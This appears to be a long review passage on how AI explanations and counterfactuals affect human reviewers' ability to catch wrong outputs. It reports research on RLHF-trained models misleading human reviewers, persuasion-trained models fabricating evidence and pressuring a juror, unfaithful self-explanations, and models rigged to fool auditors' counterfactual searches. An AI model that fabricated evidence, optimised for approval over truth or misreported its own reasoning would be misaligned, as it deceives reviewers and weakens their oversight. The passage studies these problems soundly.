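| Reasons shown | Social: right answer | Social: wrong answer | Gap | Everyday: right answer | Everyday: wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
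| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Arguing for a wrong answer raised its plausibility rating by almost half a point, but arguing for a right answer, oddly, lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious thing is "plausible", listeners infer that it is no more than plausible. The gap between right and wrong answers narrowed whichever reasons people read. Although the arguments taught people nothing about bedrooms, they blurred a distinction that people had drawn quite well without them.

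The ratings without reasons came from the team's earlier study, so some of the narrowing might reflect differences between the two groups of raters. Comparisons among the other three rows don't have this problem. A narrower gap is also not quite the same as a lower d′, because d′ depends on the spread of the ratings as well as their averages. Nobody in the experiment had to accept or reject an answer, either.

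Arguments for false answers tend to look worse than arguments for true ones to readers who know enough to notice the difference. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage on questions students had felt sure about, and it was already there in the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record. When the assistant disagreed with students, it won them over 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood (pooling the first two experiments). That implies a d′ of about 0.8, compared with roughly zero on the final questions, which students had felt unsure about.

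### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also accept an answer because it comes with an explanation, largely regardless of what the explanation says. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the effect of persuasive wording and found evidence of this instead.

In one online study, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a short profile and GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also read an explanation in one of three styles: neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 70% of the time, and participants learned the correct answer after every case.

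Reliance rose significantly only with the neutral explanation, although the researchers had expected it to rise with persuasiveness. The mildly persuasive explanation had a nearly significant effect, and the extreme one had less effect, perhaps because people found it overdone. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four groups.

When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This analysis was exploratory, and the lack of change in accuracy supports it less than it seems to. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would have risen by only two points with an AI that was right 70% of the time, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that. Still, people who saw explanations showed no sign of telling right predictions from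 wrong ones any better than people who saw only the prediction. About 30% of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read a persuasive explanation, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

Jones's students also seemed to assume from the start that the assistant was competent. They relied on it heavily in the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. The researchers had expected them to begin cautiously and come to trust an assistant that proved accurate. Among students who never got feedback, those who had heard four false arguments in a row rated the assistant's reliability at 3.9 out of 7, not significantly below the 4.5 from those who had heard four true ones.

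Language models acting as judges show a similar mixture. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often a model abandoned its answer when someone disputed it. Rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded the models more often, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They also widened the gap between how often models gave up wrong answers and how often they gave up right ones, so they informed the models as well. The most persuasive style, which the paper calls a "sure" rebuttal, had one of the smallest gaps, so its persuasiveness apparently came from something other than the quality of the argument. Human reviewers may react differently, but the result shows that one explanation can change both d′ and c, and that the most persuasive explanation needn't be the most informative.

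For years, explainable AI treated users' readiness to accept an answer as a goal. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace the field's rise to a 2016 program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program's central objective was users' trust, so the justification in the invented example would count as a success. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a system's outputs than have the system explain them.

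### Training on human approval

The mechanisms described so far don't depend on anything unusual about the AI, but developers could accidentally strengthen them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a convincing right one.

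The best-known evidence for this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and articles and another to write short programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the reading questions, a reviewer had three minutes to check an answer and its justification against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 4,000 words).

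Training raised reviewers' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed how many outputs were correct. The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
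| Programming, two simple tests standing in for a human | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setup, reviewers ended up misjudging 58.5% of outputs, which is worse than guessing at random. Training had removed flaws in both models that used to help people catch their errors. Before training, the reading model often argued for one option and then defended the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests reviewers thought to run.

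Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the reading task never received the story, so they could reward correct answers only by chance. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound convincing.

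When Chandna and his co-authors fixed these problems in one of the three setups, with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't test the other two setups or repeat the human part of the study. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't check long documents either.

Wen's figures are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people, but together the two studies suggest when it would. Training on approval produced more convincing errors when neither the model nor the judge had the information to settle the question, and more correct answers when both had it. Wen's results fit this, since models trained on actual correctness misled reviewers far less when they were wrong.

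More recent work is unambiguous about what the training rewarded. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, with another language model as the juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence on record, but its reward was essentially how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction, whatever the merits of the case.

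When the juror started out doubtful, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six afterward. Inventing claims, misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror were among the tactics most closely associated with success, as were some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish the honest tactics from the dishonest ones. Training the models to recognize fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining a few honest examples, instructions on acceptable tactics and a penalty for dishonest ones.

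The juror was a model, and developers of ordinary assistants don't reward belief change so directly. The experiment is best read as showing what the incentive produces when nothing opposes it.

### Reasons against an answer persuade too

Palta's results cast doubt on solving the problem by having the AI argue against itself. A case against the right answer lowered its rating by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the everyday ones, while a case against the wrong answer lowered its rating by only about half a point on either. Wrong answers had less room to fall, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, people were clearly not using the objections to pick out the wrong answers.

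A counter-explanation could therefore have the same defect as a justification, except that it would lower acceptance instead of raising it. Suppose it lowered acceptance of right answers from 75% to 60% and of wrong ones from 60% to 45%. This would look like a clear success in a study that measured only over-reliance, but if the AI were right 80% of the time, the reviewer's accuracy would fall by nine percentage points.

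Falsifying conditions can also persuade without informing. A doctor who reads that a raised troponin would prove the answer "muscular" wrong may become less confident in that answer before the test is done. She may also become more confident, because a system seems careful and honest when its explanation includes a way to refute its answer. In both cases, she would be reacting to the sentence rather than to anything about the patient. The test result can help her tell right answers from wrong ones, but if she never looks for it, the explanation can only persuade her.

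Psychologists have a more hopeful finding about reasons against an answer, but it concerns reasons that people think of themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. They gave people questions with two possible answers and had them list reasons for and against each before choosing. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment, people chose first and then wrote down a reason supporting their choice, a reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only writing a contradicting reason alone improved the match. This suggests that people had already thought of supporting reasons, so asking for them added nothing.

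*Known Unknowns* (2015) lists this advice to "consider the alternative" as a successful remedy for overconfidence, along with appointing a devil's advocate. But a closer match between confidence and accuracy has the same ambiguity as better accuracy. If people are overconfident on average, anything that lowers their confidence across the board will bring it closer to their accuracy, even if they are no better at knowing which of their answers are wrong.

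Another version of the exercise asks people to examine the evidence rather than doubt the conclusion. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment research on whether it deters murder. People usually judge studies that contradict their views more harshly than studies that support them. Participants stopped doing this when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, but not when they were told to be fair and unbiased.

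A reviewer could ask the same question about a justification: would this argument look just as good if the system had given the other answer? GPT-4o's two cases about the bedroom show why she should ask. The question makes her consider how much the argument is worth as evidence, whereas a general warning to be skeptical would mainly change how readily she accepts answers.

Asking people for too many objections can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable after learning it. They asked people to list either a few or many ways events could have turned out differently. Those asked for many found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many real alternatives.

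That difficulty can be a useful signal, because someone who struggles to find a second objection to a correct answer has learned something about the answer. She loses this signal when an AI writes the objections for her. A model can produce ten objections to a right answer as fluently as ten to a wrong one, so a reviewer who reads a long list probably faces the opposite risk from Sanna's participants. She may reject a right answer because it seems to have so many objections against it.

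## What does a counterfactual explanation tell a reviewer?

As the chest-pain example showed, a counterfactual explanation describes the system rather than the patient, and a reviewer can check it by rerunning the system. Even if the system can argue for almost any answer, only some counterfactuals about it are true. The reviewer still has to work out what a true counterfactual implies about the answer she is reviewing.

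### Searching for the smallest change

The best-known method comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper is about people turned down by an automated system, who have little use for a description of the system's millions of internal variables. In one example, an applicant learns that the bank refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and would have offered her one if she earned £45,000.

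To find such a statement, a computer looks for the altered input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the input the system received, here the applicant's file.
- *x*′ is an altered version of that file.
- *f*(*x*′) is the system's output for the altered file.
- *y*′ is the output the applicant wants.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the two files.
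- λ (lambda) is the weight on reaching the desired output.

The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes changing the file. When λ is small, changing little or nothing gives the lowest total penalty, so the method raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target. The search changes only the file and leaves the system's internal weights fixed, unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit the data.

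Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical applicant is from the median, and then adding up the results. A change counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

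Here is an invented system that reproduces the figures in the loan example. Its score is 0.02 × income − 0.04 × debt, with both in thousands of pounds, and it approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so she scores 0.2. Suppose the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. Each of these changes would get her the loan:

| Change | New score | Distance |
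|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 0.5 | 15/10 = 1.5 |
| Income rises to £40,000 and debt falls to £7,500 | 0.5 | 10/10 + 2.5/4 = 1.625 |
| Debt falls to £2,500 | 0.5 | 7.5/4 = 1.875 |

The first is the nearest, and the search approaches it as λ grows. The best altered file has an income of £32,500 when λ is 10, £43,750 when λ is 100, and £44,875 when λ is 1,000.

The explanation depends on how distance is measured as well as on the system. If debts varied twice as much among applicants, the third change would have a distance of only 0.94. The recommended change would then be to pay off £7,500 of her debt, even though the bank's scoring rule and decision would be the same.

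A badly chosen distance can produce counterfactuals with impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and LSAT score. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. When they didn't scale the features, the search changed one student's GPA from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, it changed LSAT scores instead of GPAs.

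Counterfactual explanations are harder to use for images, because the smallest change that flips an image classifier's output is often one that people can barely see. For the mole classifier described earlier, the nearest image it would label "harmless" might look identical to the original, and a reviewer comparing the two would learn only that the classifier is fragile.

### Exposing a faulty system

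A counterfactual can expose a fault by showing that the output depends on something that shouldn't matter. The law-school network had learned a bias against black students from its data. For one black student with an LSAT score of 28, the search found that the prediction would have been average if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. A reviewer can see that something is wrong without knowing anything else about the student.

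The absence of such a result is much weaker evidence. For the three white students in the same example, the counterfactuals changed only the LSAT score, even though the same network scored all five students and its predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating a counterfactual that doesn't change race as proof that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

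The opposite fault is an output that doesn't flip when something that should matter changes. The doctor could edit the chest-pain patient's chart so that troponin rises sharply between the two samples, then run the system again. If the output is still "muscular", the system is ignoring one of the most informative tests available. The standard search wouldn't show this directly, because it returns only changes that flip the output. The fault might still show up as an absurdly large change, such as a troponin level hundreds of times the normal limit. To test for it properly, the reviewer has to choose the change herself.

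Counterfactual explanations can help people find faults in an AI, at least in games. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested whether people could tell a normal game-playing AI from a flawed one. Without explanations, 57% identified the flawed one, compared with 90% when they saw generated images of how the game would have had to look for the AI to act differently. Similar moments from real past games in which the AI took a different action helped less, and some participants found them confusing. This is good evidence that counterfactuals can help people judge a system, but the participants weren't deciding whether to accept a particular output.

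Counterfactuals can also show that a mistake in the input mattered. Suppose the loan applicant really earns £46,000 and someone typed £30,000 into her file. She learns from the explanation that she was refused the loan because of this error, and she could prove the error with a payslip. Here the counterfactual works much like a falsifying condition, provided the system is right about what an income of £46,000 implies.

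### When the counterfactual is true and the answer is wrong

Now suppose the file is accurate and the applicant does earn £30,000. She lives rent-free with her parents, which the form doesn't ask about, and she would have repaid the loan without difficulty. The system was wrong to class her as a bad risk. It is still true that the system would have approved her at £45,000. A loan officer could confirm this by rerunning the application with the higher income, but the result wouldn't show whether she would repay.

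Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual statements describe only what the system believes, and that its beliefs "need not reflect reality". They give the example of someone who considers a person trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would trust her less if she had been born in June, but this describes only his beliefs, not whether she is trustworthy.

Their definition adapts a condition that some philosophers place on knowledge, called *sensitivity*: "If p were false, S would not believe that p." A reviewer would very much like to know whether an AI system's answer meets this condition, for example whether the system would still have answered "muscular" if the man were having a heart attack. A counterfactual explanation puts a different fact in the first half of the condition, so that it becomes "if *q* were false, S would not believe *p*." Here *q*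 might be "the ECG is normal" and *p* "the pain is muscular". The explanation is informative about *p* only to the extent that *q* and *p* occur together in real patients, and the doctor can't learn from the explanation whether they do.

Readers may mistake what would change an AI's answer for a fact about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports two experiments in which counterfactual explanations shifted people's beliefs about what causes what, even though AI systems mostly learn correlations. The effect in the first experiment was small. In the second, about half of the 271 people recruited saw a note about correlation, causation and AI systems, to see whether it would prevent the shift. A similar confusion could be dangerous in an emergency department. A doctor who kept reading that ST elevation would have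 changed the answer might come to find its absence reassuring, even though its absence doesn't rule out an early heart attack.

### Seventeen people assessing stroke patients

Few experiments have tested whether counterfactuals help people reject wrong outputs. The most direct is Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023). Seven therapists, with about 13 years' experience on average, and ten students watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated how well each patient moved, saw a small neural network's rating with an explanation, then gave a final rating.

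Everyone worked on eight cases in each of two conditions. In one, they saw a chart of the three features that most influenced the AI's rating. In the other, they saw the same chart plus counterfactuals, such as how much less the patient would have had to bend the elbow for the AI to give the lowest rating. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on five of the eight.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is the net gain in correct decisions of every kind, 29 out of 136. The paper's more detailed counts show that people accepted both wrong and right outputs less often. The table converts those counts into percentage points.

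| | Fall in acceptance of wrong outputs | Fall in acceptance of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 decisions (31 points) | 6 of 21 decisions (29 points) |
| Lay people | 28 of 50 decisions (56 points) | 4 of 30 decisions (13 points) |
| Everyone | 39 of 85 decisions (46 points) | 10 of 51 decisions (20 points) |

The therapists became less willing to accept outputs, by about the same amount whether the outputs were right or wrong. This suggests that counterfactuals made them warier but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The lay people do seem to have become better at this.

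As with justifications, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment it was right 37.5% of the time. If acceptance fell by the same amounts with an AI that was right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would drop by six or seven points. The counterfactuals would help only if the AI were right less than about 70% of the time. People in the experiment also rated their trust in the AI, at 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's actual accuracy, but because the AI was mostly wrong, any explanation that lowered people's trust would have made that trust look better calibrated.

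The benefit looks smaller on another of the study's measures, the F1 score, which is related to accuracy. Seeing a wrong AI rating lowered lay people's F1 score by 18 points with the chart alone and by 14 points with counterfactuals. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. The four-point difference for lay people is hard to reconcile with the 56-point fall in their acceptance of wrong outputs. They may already have been rating those particular patients better before they saw any explanation.

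The study had too few people to conclude much from any of these numbers. Each therapist made only three decisions about correct outputs in each condition, so the drop of six decisions could have come entirely from two therapists. The study gives some reason to think that counterfactuals make people more skeptical of an AI's output. It can't establish by how much, or whether they would make experts better at choosing which outputs to reject. It also doesn't compare counterfactuals with no explanation.

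The counterfactuals also slowed decisions from an average of 57 seconds to 75, and people found the system less useful and more frustrating. One therapist said the text could be confusing. Confusion alone might make people rely on their own judgment, which would have looked like a success with this AI.

### Understanding the system, or feeling that one does

Most other studies test whether counterfactuals help people predict what a system will do. That ability could matter to a reviewer. For example, a doctor who had learned that a system answers "muscular" whenever the first ECG is normal would know when to distrust it.

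Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 people and an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula based on weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether the stomach was full. Participants guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also read counterfactuals (John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four), a second also read causal explanations (John is over the limit because he drank four units), and a third read only the verdict. All three groups then guessed the app's verdict on 40 more people without feedback.

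| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations helped people predict the app's answers better than the verdict alone did. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain was only about two more correct predictions out of 40. Counterfactual explanations weren't significantly better than causal ones at helping people predict the answers, yet people found them clearly more satisfying and trusted the app more. The researchers worry that some explanations make people feel better about a system without teaching them how it works.

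In an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin-dosing app, people who saw contrastive rules thought they understood the app better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. They also tended to follow its advice when it was wrong.

The counterfactuals in the loan example are all about numbers, which participants in the alcohol study found especially hard. With practice, participants got better at predictions that depended on sex or a full stomach, which each had two possible values. They didn't improve on weight, units of alcohol or drinking time, whichever explanation they read.

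In *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, a thesis that Byrne supervised, Celar studied people making their own decisions instead of predicting the AI's. Counterfactuals tended to help them more than causal explanations did, in both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, when the AI's decisions were correct. The advantage disappeared when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help. Byrne summarized part of this research in a 2024 talk, *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, noting that people's preference for counterfactuals doesn't fully match how accurately they predict the AI.

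*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual counterfactual, which describes a single altered input, with one that gives a range of values for each feature. A range gives people more information about where the system's output changes. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help and saw single counterfactuals, ranges, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation.

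Only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those without explanations. They were also the only group that let the AI decide significantly more often when they had full information about the house. The paper concludes that ranges are better, but the differences among the three kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant.

Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that people improved just by staying closer to the AI's estimates, which were generally better than their own. When Röber and colleagues hid the AI's prediction and asked people to estimate both it and the price, no group did better than any other on either question. That would fit with the ranges having made people more willing to follow the AI without teaching them much about houses or the system. The published results also don't separate good AI estimates from bad ones, so they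 can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate.

### Which counterfactual, and who chooses it

One decision usually has many counterfactuals. The table alone lists three for the loan applicant, all of them true. Wachter and colleagues accept this and suggest giving people several that differ from each other. Their search makes this easy because it starts from random points and often reaches different solutions. Röber's ranges are another option, since each covers many altered inputs. Either approach helps an applicant find a change she can manage. But these explanations describe the system, so even several true ones don't give a reviewer evidence about the applicant.

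Another objection is that the suggested change may be impossible or harmful. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, give the example of an algorithm advising an 80-year-old with a heart condition to take up intensive outdoor running to lower the risk of diabetes. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, note that counterfactuals designed to change as few features as possible often fail to give usable advice or to persuade people to follow it.

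Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend letting the algorithm alter only features that people can change, adding rules that block implausible suggestions, and having a language model check what remains. They built a heart-disease chatbot along these lines and tested it with 34 people, but they didn't measure whether users caught wrong predictions.

These repairs are sensible for giving advice, but they could make counterfactuals less useful to reviewers. Nobody can change their race, so a search restricted to changeable features would never have revealed the law-school network's bias. Bhattacharya and colleagues also imagine an algorithm that advises an overweight young patient to exercise less. Their rules would rightly block this absurd advice. But the advice would also reveal that the model associates exercise with higher risk in this patient, which a doctor should know when deciding whether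 to trust the prediction. A system that serves both purposes would need to show patients the filtered list and reviewers the unfiltered one.

The last objection is that a developer can manipulate the explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack et al., 2021) shows that a developer can train a model to look fair when auditors run a standard counterfactual search. With a slight change to the input, however, the same search gives members of a favored group a much easier route to approval. This works because a tiny change in the search's starting point can lead to a quite different result.

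A bank could also manipulate reviewers more simply, by choosing which true counterfactual to show. It could say that a different income would have changed the decision and leave out that a different postcode would have too. Rerunning the system with the different income would confirm the bank's statement but wouldn't reveal the effect of the postcode. The best protection is to let reviewers or auditors try changes of their own. When a language model states a counterfactual about itself without searching for changes that would flip its output, the statement may not even be true.

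### The right to an explanation in European law

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly for legal reasons. They argued in 2017 that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. They saw counterfactuals as a way to explain decisions without forcing companies to reveal how their systems work.

The law has since moved toward them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weight.

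The judges held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. If a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

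The judges also discussed something close to a counterfactual explanation. They said the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which allows counterfactuals without requiring them.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. A counterfactual helps when the recorded data are wrong, since it shows which errors mattered. It helps less when the data are right and the prediction is wrong. CK might learn what income would have got her the contract, but she would need evidence about her own finances to show that she could afford €10 a month.

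Her case also shows why it matters which system the counterfactual describes. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the information CK had received didn't match the facts. According to that information, her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had found the opposite. A counterfactual calculated from the equally weighted score could have been accurate about that score and still had nothing to do with the refusal. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" should rule that out, but CK couldn't check compliance without access to the system or help from a court.

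## Can a language model say truthfully what would change its answer?

A search program finds a counterfactual by running the system on altered inputs until the output flips, so what it reports is true of the system. A language model asked what would have changed its answer can state a counterfactual without any search. It generates this text the same way it generated the answer, and the text may not describe how the model behaves. Self-explanations are attractive because they avoid the gradient calculations and optimization problems that *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) associates with older methods.

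An explanation might read, "If the ECG had shown ST elevation, I would have answered 'heart attack.'" The wording doesn't show whether this came from a search over changed inputs or from the model's guess about itself. To find out whether it is true, someone has to run the model again with ST elevation in the ECG.

### Testing a model's claim about itself

The usual test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
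2. The model states a change to the input that would flip its answer.
3. The researchers make that change and put the question to the model again in a new conversation.

The new conversation matters because a model that can see its earlier claim may simply go along with it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied this test to medical questions. In one case, the model chose a dose of 1,500 units and claimed that it would choose 3,000 if the patient weighed 100 kg instead of 50. It did choose 3,000 when given the heavier patient. In another case, the model claimed that its answer about a tissue finding would change if the patient were a 24-year-old woman instead of a man, but it gave the same answer for the woman. A doctor who read that claim would have wrongly believed that the answer depended on the patient's sex.

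A claim can also fail by describing a far larger change than necessary. "If the patient had weighed 300 kg, I would have given a higher dose" may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone find the weight at which the model's answer changes.

### Changes that are too large or too small

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of failure. The researchers gave seven models three simple prediction tasks: whether someone's income exceeds $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had two to four features, such as age and blood pressure. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would flip any given answer.

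When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that worked. On the income task, an average of 97% of the changes flipped the answer. But most changes were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its counterfactuals described the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. These counterfactuals explain little, since anyone would expect the model to price such a house highly.

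The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. The models overcorrected by making changes that were often too small, and on the income task only 36% of their changes flipped the answer. The table shows o3's results. Overshoot is how much larger a successful change was than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
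|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, any change allowed | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| Overshoot, smallest change requested | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Exactly the smallest change, any change allowed | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the smallest change, smallest change requested | 26% | 24% | 18% |

Only about 40% of o3's changes flipped its answer under the instruction in the second row, which makes the low overshoot there less impressive. A small edit flips the answer only when the case was already close to the boundary, and then it can't overshoot by much.

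Mayne and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the models failed because their answers were too unstable to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. They also ruled out an inability to calculate which change was smallest, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases every time in a separate test.

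The models may not have tried to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, the model never considered whether a change would flip its own answer, and it often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of successful changes only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training does not encourage this skill because it never rewards models for predicting what they would do in a separate conversation.

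All seven models are now out of date, and larger models seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and simple logical inferences. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. This trend can't continue for long, since the share can't exceed 100%, but it suggests that some of the failures were due to weak models.

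Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model first name the evidence behind its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as relevant, so a reviewer would probably have preferred them to the edits made without this step. But the new edits flipped the answer less often, so they were less truthful about what would change it.

Software can easily catch the false claims. A program could run the model on each change the model proposes and show the reviewer only those that flip the answer. If lowering a patient's blood pressure from 135 to 110 flips the answer, the program can try values in between to find roughly where the flip occurs. But the program is then doing the search that the model's explanation was supposed to replace, and that search is harder for a free-text chart, which has far more possible edits than a table with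 four columns.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Most explanations don't name a specific change that would alter the model's answer, but they still imply how it would answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing explanations for *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

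GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. This implies that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on GPT-4's explanations were right 81–84% of the time, compared with about 77% for GPT-3.5's. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's answers, so training on human approval would be unlikely to make explanations better predictors.

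Those figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or a third. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. Five other models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 11% to 37% of the possible gain.

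This is evidence that models' explanations reflect how they behave, but it is less clear that the models have any special knowledge of themselves. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that a model from another family could also supply, presumably about how a competent model would reason about such a case.

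Between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one driving dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone relying on its reasonable-sounding principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

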